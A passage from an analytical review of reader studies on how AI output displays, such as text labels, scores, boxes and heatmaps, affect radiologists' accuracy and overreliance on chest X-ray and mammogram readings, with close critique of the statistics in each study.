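A larger study would narrow the intervals, but ten readers is more than the median of 5.5 in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed. Many experiments on AI in radiology would have been unlikely to detect an effect of this size unless their readers responded very consistently.

### Could the study's design have hidden a benefit?

The pattern may be due to chance. All three displays contained the text, so if the pattern is real, the additions somehow cancelled the text's benefit.

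Tang and colleagues suggest that the limit of 25 seconds may have left too little time to use the more complex displays. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also warned against crowded screens, which they linked to mental effort and slower decisions. But the time limit doesn't explain the results well, because the overlay display had the most to look at and still had a higher AUC than text and score, which added only a single value to the text. A time limit could even favour an overlay, because it shows where the nodule is, while a radiologist who reads only that there is one must spend part of the 25 seconds looking for it. Researchers would have to vary the limit to settle the question, and this study used only one.

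The software showed the score and overlay only on X-rays it classified as positive, so the three displays gave the same information on every X-ray it classified as clear. The overlay could help or hurt only on the flagged X-rays, which dilutes any effect it had overall. However, dilution would pull the richer displays towards the 0.87 result for text alone. It can explain why an overlay adds little to text, but not why the two richer displays ended up at 0.77 and 0.80.

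The rule may also have made the score less useful. If the AI rated a faint nodule just below its threshold, a visible score might prompt the radiologist to look again, but radiologists in this study saw no score on such images. On a flagged image, a middling score or an overlay slightly off the nodule could give the radiologist a reason to dismiss a correct finding. That would be underreliance, and checking for it requires each reader's answers on the images where the AI was right.

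The study also tested only one product and one style of overlay. Other tools may mark nodules more accurately or clearly. A press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Seoul study in which a high-accuracy AI with a colour-coded location map improved lung cancer detection among 30 readers. In one case, a chest radiologist with 16 years of experience first read an X-ray as normal. After the AI gave an 89% score and highlighted an area overlapping the diaphragm, the radiologist marked a cancer there, and CT showed a mass 6.8 cm across. The readers' improvement was measured against reading without AI, so it doesn't show how much the map contributed.

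The style of marking could also matter. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, five trainee radiologists read emergency patients' X-rays with three styles of marking, including heatmaps and outlines. Unlike the Melbourne study, this one could compare the styles with each other.

Extra information also made no clear difference in a CT study. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) compared unexplained with explained AI output for lung nodules and found no significant difference in radiologists' assessments. The radiologists assessed each case on their own before they saw the AI's recommendation. CT is a different task from chest X-ray because the reader can scroll through the nodule in slices instead of searching for it behind a rib. Even so, the result makes it less likely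 that the Melbourne finding is due only to one company's interface.

### The display they liked and the display they did best with

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with text, score and overlay. If each had picked one of the three displays at random, eight or more would have chosen this one only about 0.3% of the time, so the preference is clear even in such a small group. However, the group's AUC was lower with this display (0.80) than with text alone (0.87).

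In Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, Tang cited the discrepancy as a warning against designing interfaces simply around what users prefer. That advice is sound even if the difference of 0.07 is due to chance, because the radiologists liked the overlay display but did not measurably benefit from it. We can't conclude that they preferred what was bad for them, because the published comparison is between group averages and doesn't show whether the eight who favoured the overlay display did better with text.

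The radiologists may also have valued benefits that AUC does not measure. An overlay lets a radiologist quickly check what the AI's advice refers to, and it could make reading less tiring without making it more accurate. The abstract does not report reading time or the reasons for the radiologists' choice.

Developers often rely on the kind of evidence that Jennifer Tang, who led the Melbourne study, warns about. In a conference poster, C. Tang and Seah, two employees of Annalise.ai, concluded that users had responded well to the company's interpretability features in several rounds of interviews. Researchers can also favor such features. Zhao and colleagues argue that tools which give only a probability or a yes-or-no answer are less useful in the clinic because they don't visualize or explain their conclusions. The Melbourne study, one of those they reviewed, does not support this view.

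Preferences also vary with who is asked and what the choices are. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heatmap, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. A later experiment in Oxford looked at clinicians' preferences among heatmaps and text explanations. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives* wanted to form their own impression first, then switch the heatmap on and off over the original image. The Melbourne study didn't include that kind of display.

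## Boxes and deliberately wrong AI results: the Brown University study

The Melbourne study did not separate the X-rays its AI got right from those it got wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a sham AI so they could choose which results would be wrong. In their pilot study at Brown University, radiologists made far more errors on X-rays with a wrong AI result than they made on the same X-rays without AI. They missed fewer of the cancers on these X-rays in the session where the AI drew boxes round suspicious areas, even though none of those cancers had a box.

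### One set of X-rays, four sessions

Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with an average of almost four months between sessions. Half the X-rays came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer and half from patients whose CT scans showed no nodule or mass. For each image, each radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT and how confident they were. Not recommending a CT for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative, and recommending one for a patient without cancer counted as a false positive.

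Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist on the team, chose every AI result himself, but the radiologists thought they were trying out several AI programs. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud over a video call. The results were identical in all three AI sessions and wrong for 12 images, with four cancers marked "Normal" and eight healthy chests marked "Abnormal". The radiologists were told that each program had an AUC above 0.85, which was true of the sham results (0.87).

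The sessions differed in what the radiologists heard about the AI and whether they saw boxes:

- No AI: this session always came first.
- Result kept: the experimenter said that in clinical use the AI's result would stay in the patient's file.
- Result deleted: the experimenter said that the result would not stay in the file.
- Result kept, with a box: the instructions were the same as for "result kept", but a thin white box covering a sixth to a quarter of one lung appeared whenever the AI result was "abnormal". This session always came last.

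The two AI sessions without boxes came second and third, in an order that varied between radiologists.

The analysis covers five of the six radiologists. The team excluded one who had guessed that the experiment might be about the radiologists' own behaviour and had not noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting results. All six are co-authors of the paper, though they learned its real purpose only after the last session.

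### How much harm did the wrong results do?

| Error rate | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, AI wrong (4 images) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False positives, AI wrong (8 images) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| False negatives, AI right (41 images) | 11.7% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| False positives, AI right (37 images) | 22.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

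For the 12 images with wrong results, the published p-values are:

| Comparison | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, no box, against no AI | .006 | .01 |
| Deleted, no box, against no AI | .009 | .008 |
| Kept, with box, against no AI | .02 | .052 |
| Kept against deleted, both without box | .13 | .03 |
| Kept without box against kept with box | .04 | .19 |

Wrong results increased errors in every session with AI. The paper's abstract describes all six increases, compared with reading without AI, as significant, but the increase in false positives with a box narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

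Unlike the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the Brown study also had participants read the same images without AI. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*, Grayson Baird, the team's statistician, criticized a German and Dutch mammogram study for lacking this baseline.

However, the unaided figure of 2.7% for false negatives is probably too low. Bernstein and colleagues explain in their supplement that Atalay picked the images for wrong results from those the group had read relatively well in the session without AI. The four cancers he chose were small or subtle, yet the radiologists had missed them less often than the other 41 cancers (2.7% against 11.7%). Some of that success was probably luck that would not have recurred in a second unaided reading, a problem Yu and colleagues also described. If the true unaided rate was nearer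 12%, wrong results raised false negatives by about 21 percentage points rather than 30 in the "kept, no box" session.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that their choice of images made the effect look smaller, since radiologists are harder to mislead on images they read well. That may also be true, and only a second session without AI could show which bias was larger. A lucky baseline is a less likely explanation for the rise in false positives, because the unaided radiologists already got about half of those eight images wrong. That error rate is strangely high for images supposedly chosen from those the group had read well.

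The AI still helped overall. Weighted by the number of images, the error rate was about 19% without AI, 16% with the AI result kept, 15% with it deleted and 13% with a box. The AI was right on 78 of the 90 images, and the gains there outweighed the losses on the other 12.

The radiologists' average confidence did not fall when the AI misled them. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, it was 4.3 out of 5 without AI and between 4.4 and 4.6 with it.

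### Does it matter if the AI's result stays on file?

When the AI was wrong, radiologists made more errors if they thought its result would stay in the patient's file. The difference was significant for false positives (86.0% against 80.5%) but not for false negatives (33.0% against 26.7%).

Baird thinks radiologists fear being blamed. A radiologist may be right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, he told The Brown Daily Herald, but the one mistake is "now in the patient's file, so that can be used against you". This fear has some basis in the United States. Bernstein, an experimental psychologist, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people consider a radiologist more liable for missing a disease that the AI had flagged than for missing it without AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli,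 Merane and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI recommendation.

Nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit, so the effect of that pressure could be larger in practice. But if a permanent record makes radiologists more compliant, they should also agree more often when the AI is right, and they did not. When the AI was correct, error rates in the kept and deleted sessions differed by at most one percentage point. The radiologists had little room to improve on the cancers, but they had some on the healthy images, where they still disagreed with a correct "normal" about one time in ten.

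Five radiologists each read eight images, which makes 40 readings per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. That is weak evidence that keeping the AI results on file has an effect.

### Why did false negatives fall on images without a box?

A box appeared only when the AI result was "abnormal". For the four cancers that the AI missed, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" and an unmarked X-ray in all three AI sessions. Yet the false negative rate was 33.0% in the "kept, no box" session and 20.7% in the box session. Since the screen was the same, the difference must come from something else in the sessions or from chance.

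Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort. The AI called 49 of the 90 images abnormal, and the box on each of these narrowed the area to search. The radiologists may have had more attention left for the 41 images without a box, and so found more of the cancers the AI had missed.

Research on mammograms supports part of this account. In an eye-tracking study described by RSNA, the AI's region marks acted as visual cues that guided radiologists' attention. That evidence concerns marked images, but the Brown explanation depends on the saved effort carrying over to unmarked ones. The Brown team did not report eye movements or reading times, so the data can't show whether it did. On the 37 healthy images that the AI correctly called normal, which also had no box, the readers' error rate was almost the same with and without boxes elsewhere in the session. More careful reading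 might be expected to reduce those errors too, though it could mainly help readers find cancers.

The order of the sessions offers a simpler explanation. The box session always came last, after the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times. They never learned the right answers, and the long gaps would have weakened their memory of particular images. But they could have become better at this narrow task, or warier of AI after two sessions with results that sometimes looked wrong. Bernstein and colleagues put the boxes last so that radiologists would not remember the marked locations in later sessions. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means the study can't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of practice. Showing boxes to half the radiologists in their first AI session and never showing them to the other half would have avoided this problem.

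Practice is less likely to explain the difference between keeping and deleting results, because the order of those sessions was nearly balanced. Three of the five radiologists had the "kept" session before the "deleted" one, and two had the reverse.

After seeing dozens of boxes, a radiologist could also take an unmarked X-ray as a sign that there was nothing to find. Studies of mammograms suggest that missing marks do have this effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, in which ten readers used a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on the images slightly less often with AI.

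But the box session had fewer false negatives, and reassurance of this kind would have led to more. The missing box could explain the drop only if radiologists took it as a warning that the AI had located nothing and they had to search the whole image alone. This is possible, but the word "Normal" already gave them the same information in the sessions without boxes, and practice explains the drop with fewer assumptions.

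### Twenty readings

Four images read by five radiologists make 20 readings per session. The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't match whole readings exactly, but 33.0% of 20 is between six and seven and 20.7% is about four. The finding that boxes protect radiologists from missing cancers is therefore based on a difference of two or three readings.

Suppose the counts were seven and four, and the three readings that differed all changed from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way 25% of the time, as with three coin tosses. The published p-value of .04 is much lower because the team's model makes further assumptions about how the readings vary. That p-value also comes from one of two tests of the box on wrong results, and a standard correction for two tests would require a p-value below .025.

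The eight healthy images that the AI called abnormal test the box more directly, because here the radiologists saw one. The team placed it over an area where crowded vessels or overlapping shadows could pass for disease. False positives should have fallen if the box helped radiologists check the advice, and risen if it made the advice more persuasive. The rate was 80.5% with a box and 86.0% without one, a difference of about two readings in 40 (p = .19). The paper nevertheless lists fewer false positives with a box among its key points. The data don't show that the box made this kind of error less or more likely. By contrast, RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that a larger experiment from Johns Hopkins and Maryland found signs that physicians rely too much on AI that points to a specific area.

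The evidence is better for correct boxes. For the 41 cancers that the AI correctly called abnormal, the radiologists missed the cancer in 4.9% of readings without a box and 2.2% with one (p < .001), or about ten versus four or five readings out of 205. A box around the tumour could plausibly help a radiologist see it, although practice could have contributed here too.

### Heatmaps and wrong advice on mammograms

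In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues also report fewer errors when radiologists could see which image regions influenced the AI's advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, and then with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion.

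AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they saw it after their own first reading, they wrongly changed their answer in 33.9% of readings without a heatmap and 17.2% with one.

These results come from many more readings than the Brown result, and the radiologists could see the heatmaps when they made their decisions. But the heatmap phase again came last, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The altered advice may also have been unusually easy to catch. If the heatmaps came from the AI's original analysis, they showed the evidence for its original recommendation, not the altered one. In a real error, the same computation produces both the heatmap and the wrong recommendation.

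Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to different displays. One group saw only the AI's suggestions for 15 mammogram examinations, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a list of the case's attributes. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps. There was one suggestion for each breast, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever display they had. The heatmaps stayed hidden until a radiologist clicked a button, so some radiologists may not have looked at them for every case.

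## A score alone or a score with a heatmap: the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of a mark on a chest X-ray than the Melbourne or Brown study did. All 113 radiologists saw the same score from a real AI, and some of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Those who saw heatmaps were more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays. They did not find more lesions, and they overruled the AI's mistakes slightly less often than radiologists who saw only a score. Later authors have still cited the experiment as evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch such mistakes.

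### Fifty X-rays and a score out of 100

The radiologists all worked in the United States and took part online in early 2024. Their pay did not depend on how well they did. Each judged the same 50 X-rays from Stanford's public CheXpert collection, answering yes or no to whether a lung lesion (a nodule or mass) was visible. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion and 43 showed none. The radiologists had 35 minutes in all and could not go back to an earlier image.

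All the radiologists saw the X-ray, an enlarged view beside it that followed the mouse, and the AI's score. 61 of them saw only this, while the other 52 also saw a second copy of the X-ray with a Grad-CAM heatmap laid over it, so they could compare the marked and unmarked images. The AI was a DenseNet-121 network from the heatmap benchmark by Saporta and colleagues.

The score ran from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none). The team told participants that a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. The team used this unusual scale to match a parallel experiment in a factory. According to the supplement by Senoner and colleagues, they placed the network's decision threshold at 90, spread the suspicious results over the range from 0 to 90 and compressed the rest into the last ten points. A score of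 85 therefore indicated a suspected lesion, even though it looks reassuring.

Of the 122 radiologists who started, four did not finish and two ran out of time. The team excluded one more for giving the same answer to every image, and two whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their group's average. It had registered these exclusion rules in advance. The heatmap's benefit stayed between 4.0 and 5.3 percentage points under every combination of rules the team tried, although it narrowly missed statistical significance under one. The heatmap group averaged 15.4 years of experience and the other group 11.9, but adjusting for this difference barely changed the result.

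### Fewer false alarms, the same number of lesions

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Healthy X-rays judged correctly | about 68% | about 77% | 93% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | |
| Typical time per image | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds | |

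The heatmap raised balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct classification for diseased and healthy images, by 4.7 percentage points (95% CI 1.1 to 8.3, p = .010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain must come from the healthy images. Senoner and colleagues don't give the rates for healthy images in the text, but the other figures imply about 68% for the score group (2 × 79.1 − 90.4) and about 77% for the heatmap group. The average radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays with the score alone and on about 10 with the heatmap.

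Both numbers are high. A radiologist who saw lesions in a quarter to a third of healthy patients would send many people for unnecessary scans. Senoner and colleagues explain that radiologists err on the side of caution because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an extra CT. The mix of images may have encouraged this caution, since 14% showed a lesion, whereas in practice about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a nodule.

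With so many false alarms, anything that made the radiologists more willing to accept the AI's negative results would have improved their performance, because the AI was right about 40 of the 42 X-rays it judged clear. A heatmap could do this by showing that the AI had found nothing that looked like a lesion. It could also have made the AI's result easier to understand than a number on a confusing scale. The words "no lesion suspected" might then have worked just as well, but no group was shown them. This could also partly explain why the overlay brought no significant gain in Melbourne, where the software already gave its result as text.

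The medical experiment had no group working without AI, because the team wanted to keep the two main groups large. It is therefore unknown whether either display improved on unaided reading. The AI alone judged 45 of the 50 images correctly, while radiologists averaged about 36 with the score and 40 with the heatmap. But the AI found only five of the seven lesions, while both groups of radiologists found more than six on average.

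The heatmap didn't slow the radiologists down; the small difference in time was well within chance (p = .348). Both groups typically spent about ten seconds on an image, although the limit allowed an average of 42. The heatmap also made little difference to their stated trust. On a seven-point scale, agreement that they could trust the AI averaged 3.9 in the score group and 4.1 in the heatmap group. The heatmap changed their decisions more than their stated trust, the reverse of the pattern Ud Din and colleagues found across medical imaging.

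### Did the heatmaps help radiologists overrule the AI?

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to make experts more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. As expected, radiologists with the heatmap followed more of the right advice than those with only the score (82.1% compared with 72.4%, p = .001). But they also overruled less of the wrong advice (50.8% compared with 57.7%). The paper reports no statistical test of this second difference, and the team's preregistered hypotheses covered following right advice but not overruling wrong advice.

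The experiment by Gaube and colleagues left open whether arrows improved doctors' judgement or just made them more likely to agree with the advice. In this experiment, we can compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice. The score group followed 72.4% of the right advice and 42.3% of the wrong advice, a gap of 30.1 points. The heatmap group followed 82.1% and 49.2%, a gap of 32.9 points. Agreement rose by similar amounts for both kinds of advice, and the radiologists' ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed.

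Agreeing more readily with this AI still helped radiologists overall. On average, a radiologist with the heatmap made 4.4 more correct decisions on the 45 images where the AI was right and 0.3 fewer on the five where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with a worse AI, the heatmap would reduce total correct decisions only if the AI were wrong on more than 58% of images. However, the rates might well change, and the calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

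In the factory, heatmaps did help people overrule the AI. Among 48 Siemens workers checking circuit boards for defects, heatmaps raised the share of wrong AI results that workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9% (p = .007). They also raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points. The workers also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, but radiologists have no equivalent because healthy chests differ from one another.

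The misreading of the medical result probably starts with a sentence in the paper's discussion, which gives the "prime reason" for the improvement: experts are more likely to follow accurate predictions and overrule wrong ones. The sentence directly follows a factory result and fits the factory data, but it refers to "domain experts" in general. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper, describes only the chest X-ray experiment and concludes, contrary to the medical data, that heatmaps helped professionals override incorrect AI outputs more effectively.

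The mammogram experiment by Pesapane and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice less often with heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the rate fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. But the errors in that advice were artificial, and the heatmaps may have contradicted them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the network made the errors itself, as it would in practice.

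### Five wrong images

The AI made only five errors on the 50 images for the radiologists to catch. It missed two of the seven lesions, a detection rate of 71.4%, and raised false alarms on three of the 43 healthy images, so it classified 93% of those correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 82.2%. Senoner and colleagues list these counts in a supplementary table.

Only 565 of the 5,650 assessments involved wrong advice. If those 565 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the heatmap's effect would run from readers overruling errors about 15 percentage points less often to about one point more often. Chance could then explain the difference, but a large benefit from the heatmap would be hard to reconcile with the data.

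Even this interval is too narrow for a general claim, because the 565 assessments were all of the same five images. Recruiting a thousand more radiologists would give a more precise estimate of how they respond to those five, but would show almost nothing about how they respond to other errors. The groups differed by about a third of an image per radiologist. A single false alarm with an unusually convincing heatmap could produce that whole difference, if radiologists with the heatmap overruled that one error 35 percentage points less often and treated the other four the same. Five different errors, with patches in less plausible places, might have reversed the result.

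The main result has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its confidence interval accounts for differences among radiologists but not for the choice of the 50 images. Forty-three healthy X-rays support a conclusion about false alarms much better than five wrong results support one about overreliance, but all 43 came from one hospital's collection and were analyzed by one network.

The average of 50.8% combines two kinds of error, and the heatmap group overruled the AI's misses more often than its false alarms. Radiologists in both groups found an average of about 6.3 of the seven lesions. The AI had found five, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the two it missed. The heatmap group overruled about 2.5 of the AI's five errors, which leaves at most 1.2 of the three false alarms. This group therefore caught at least two-thirds of the lesions the AI had missed, and reported a lesion on at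 least 60% of the healthy X-rays it had wrongly flagged. The score group did so on at least 48% of them. Because these two ranges overlap, it is unclear whether the heatmaps made false alarms more believable. Some of these healthy X-rays would probably have looked suspicious even without the AI's advice.

It is also unclear how well the heatmaps marked the lesions. Senoner and colleagues checked them by comparing Grad-CAM with two other methods on the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, and found similar patterns (average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63). The methods broadly agree, but they could all be highlighting the wrong spot. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, heatmaps did worst on small findings, and many lung lesions are small.

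Finally, the radiologists did not know how accurate the AI was. If they had known that it missed two lesions in seven but raised few false alarms, they could have trusted it more when it reported a lesion than when it reported none. Instead, they could judge its advice only by their own reading of each image, the score and, in one group, the heatmap. That may have given the heatmap more influence than it would have in a hospital where doctors know how accurate the tool is.

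### Reviews of similar experiments

Other experiments on medical AI have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five showed an improvement, six showed no effect and two showed that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often.

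In the list of studies in their 2025 preprint, Jackson and colleagues include the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment both among the five improvements and among the three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Both classifications match the published percentages, though the second is based on five images and a difference that nobody tested. The five improvements also include the 2023 arrow experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which all the advice was correct.

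The count is a poor guide to whether a heatmap will help someone read a chest X-ray, because Jackson and colleagues defined explanations broadly and the 13 studies cover topics from sore throats to the choice of antidepressants. Counting studies also gives small and large ones equal weight, and a study may find "no effect" because it was too small to detect one.

Ud Din and colleagues report a more favourable count, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and no change in four. Many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help, so the advice itself may account for much of the improvement. Jackson and colleagues' count is more relevant to what an explanation adds.

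In studies that isolate the explanation, the average benefits tend to be modest. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how accurately 76 dermatologists made diagnoses when given plain AI advice and when given explained advice. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (p = .013), but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Senoner and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on hospital patients in which explanations added just 1.5 points, and suggest that the effect was smaller because participants also saw a deliberately biased AI, which could have lowered their trust. If so, the benefit of an explanation depends partly on how good the AI appears to be.

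### A defence of explanations made after the fact

The experiment is also part of a philosophical dispute about post hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, which a separate method produces after the AI has reached its result. Critics argue that such explanations only approximate the AI's reasoning and so give doctors a false sense of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. Others cite evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI too much.

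*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the AI's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, yet people rely on those explanations. Scientific models are also useful despite being literally false. The paper's main medical evidence for a gain in accuracy is the 4.7-point improvement among radiologists.

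That evidence supports Hatherley and colleagues' claim that heatmaps can make doctors using AI more accurate under some conditions. But they wrongly describe the radiologists as more accurate "in identifying lung lesions". Both groups identified the same share of lesions, and the gain came from classifying more healthy X-rays correctly.

Hatherley and colleagues' second claim is that post hoc explanations can help people distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs. As evidence, they quote the sentence about experts being "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong" and present it as the reason clinicians improved. But the radiologists overruled fewer AI errors with heatmaps, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew by less than three points. The factory results would have been better evidence, although they don't concern clinicians and rest on only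 five AI errors. Hatherley and colleagues also cite other research in which explanations reduced overreliance, so their case doesn't depend entirely on this experiment.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether an unfaithful explanation can help. Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that contributed to a DenseNet-121 network's score, so these heatmaps were much closer to the network's computation than the critics' general description suggests, even if they could not show why a region contributed. To test whether this closeness matters, researchers could give a third group sham heatmaps that look plausible but have no connection to the score. If those radiologists also raised fewer false alarms, the benefit would come from the persuasive effect of a coloured picture, as the critics fear.

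Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overreliance and suggest ways to limit it, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. From the start, the radiologists in this experiment saw the score, and one group also saw the heatmap.

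## Boxes on the image or a typical example: the Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland compared two kinds of explanation in a study published in *Radiology* in November 2024. Some doctors saw a box on the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. The team spread wrong AI advice over more cases than in the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment, where all the radiologists saw the same five AI errors.

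When the AI's advice was right, doctors shown boxes on the image were more accurate than those shown a typical example, and they spent less time on the advice. When the advice was wrong, both groups reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. The team warned that boxes may lead doctors to rely on the AI without checking it, but this warning depends on a measure that can rise simply because doctors answer faster.

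### Eight cases and two explanations

The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 non-experts (internists and emergency doctors) practising in the United States. Most (166) were residents, and half had practised for three years or less. They took part online between April and September 2022 for a $10 gift card. The team excluded another 54 people who failed an attention check.

Each doctor read the eight cases from the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, again with six right suggestions and two wrong ones. The two cases with wrong advice were picked at random for each doctor, so the experiment covers eight different errors. Of the 1,735 answers in the analysis, 429 were for cases with wrong advice.

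For each case, the doctor read a short patient history and opened the X-ray in a viewer. When the doctor was ready, the advice appeared beside the image. It came from a fictitious AI tool called ChestAId, which the team described as about as good as experts, and it included an explanation and a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The doctor could accept the advice, edit it, or reject it and write a diagnosis from scratch. Doctors saw the image before the advice but did not record a diagnosis at that point, so it is impossible to count how many changed their minds.

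In one group, a box marked the region that had supposedly informed the advice. In the other, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis appeared next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Prinster and colleagues class the boxes as local explanations and the examples as global ones. Three radiologists on the team prepared both kinds of explanation, for wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

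The boxes and typical examples differed in more than whether they were local or global. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* distinguishes an explanation's purpose (describing the diagnostic process or justifying one diagnosis) from its means, such as highlighting or examples, and the two displays differed in both. The example images were also less global than the label suggests, since each case had its own. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses "global" only for accounts of how a model behaves on average across all its predictions. The experiment therefore shows how boxes compare with typical examples, and a different global explanation might have done better or worse.

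No group had advice without an explanation, and nobody read an X-ray without AI. If doctors did better with boxes, the boxes may have helped or the examples may have hindered them. The 2021 experiment offers a rough check because it gave unexplained advice on the same cases. When the advice was right, a group with the same mix of radiologists and non-experts would have scored about 84% in that experiment. The doctors shown examples scored 85.3%, which suggests that the examples had little effect and the boxes helped. But the 2021 experiment used different doctors, half of whom thought the advice came from a human and none of whom saw a confidence figure.

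### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| | Box | Typical example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, advice right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | +7.5 points |
| Correct diagnosis, advice wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | −2.5 points |
| Time on the advice, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds | −3.7 seconds |
| Time on the advice, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds | −4.0 seconds |

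When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes made about half as many errors as those who saw examples (7.2% against 14.7%), and the difference remained significant after the team corrected for multiple tests (p < .001). When the advice was wrong, doctors who saw boxes made slightly more errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39).

Whether the advice was right mattered far more than how the AI explained it. Among doctors shown boxes, 97% recognized the hiatus hernia when the AI named it, and 22% did when the AI called the X-ray normal. Doctors received right or wrong advice at random, so the advice must have caused most of that gap. RSNA was therefore justified in announcing that incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions. But without unaided readings for comparison, nobody can tell how much the right advice helped and how much the wrong advice hurt.

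The scores with wrong advice are much lower than those from 2021, when a group with this mix of doctors would have scored about 45%. This is partly because the scoring was stricter. In 2021, any rejection of wrong advice counted as accurate, but here the doctor also had to give the correct diagnosis. A doctor who rejected the supposed lung nodule but missed the broken rib scored nothing, although doctors also miss findings on hard cases without AI, and such a miss isn't overreliance. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how many doctors followed the wrong advice.

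The p-value of .39 also does not show that boxes are harmless when the AI is wrong, because the counts are compatible with boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 percentage points or raising it by about 6. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 12 points or more. To detect a true difference of 2.5 points, the team would have needed roughly 4,700 answers to wrong advice in each group, about twenty times as many as it had. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the experiment may have been too small.

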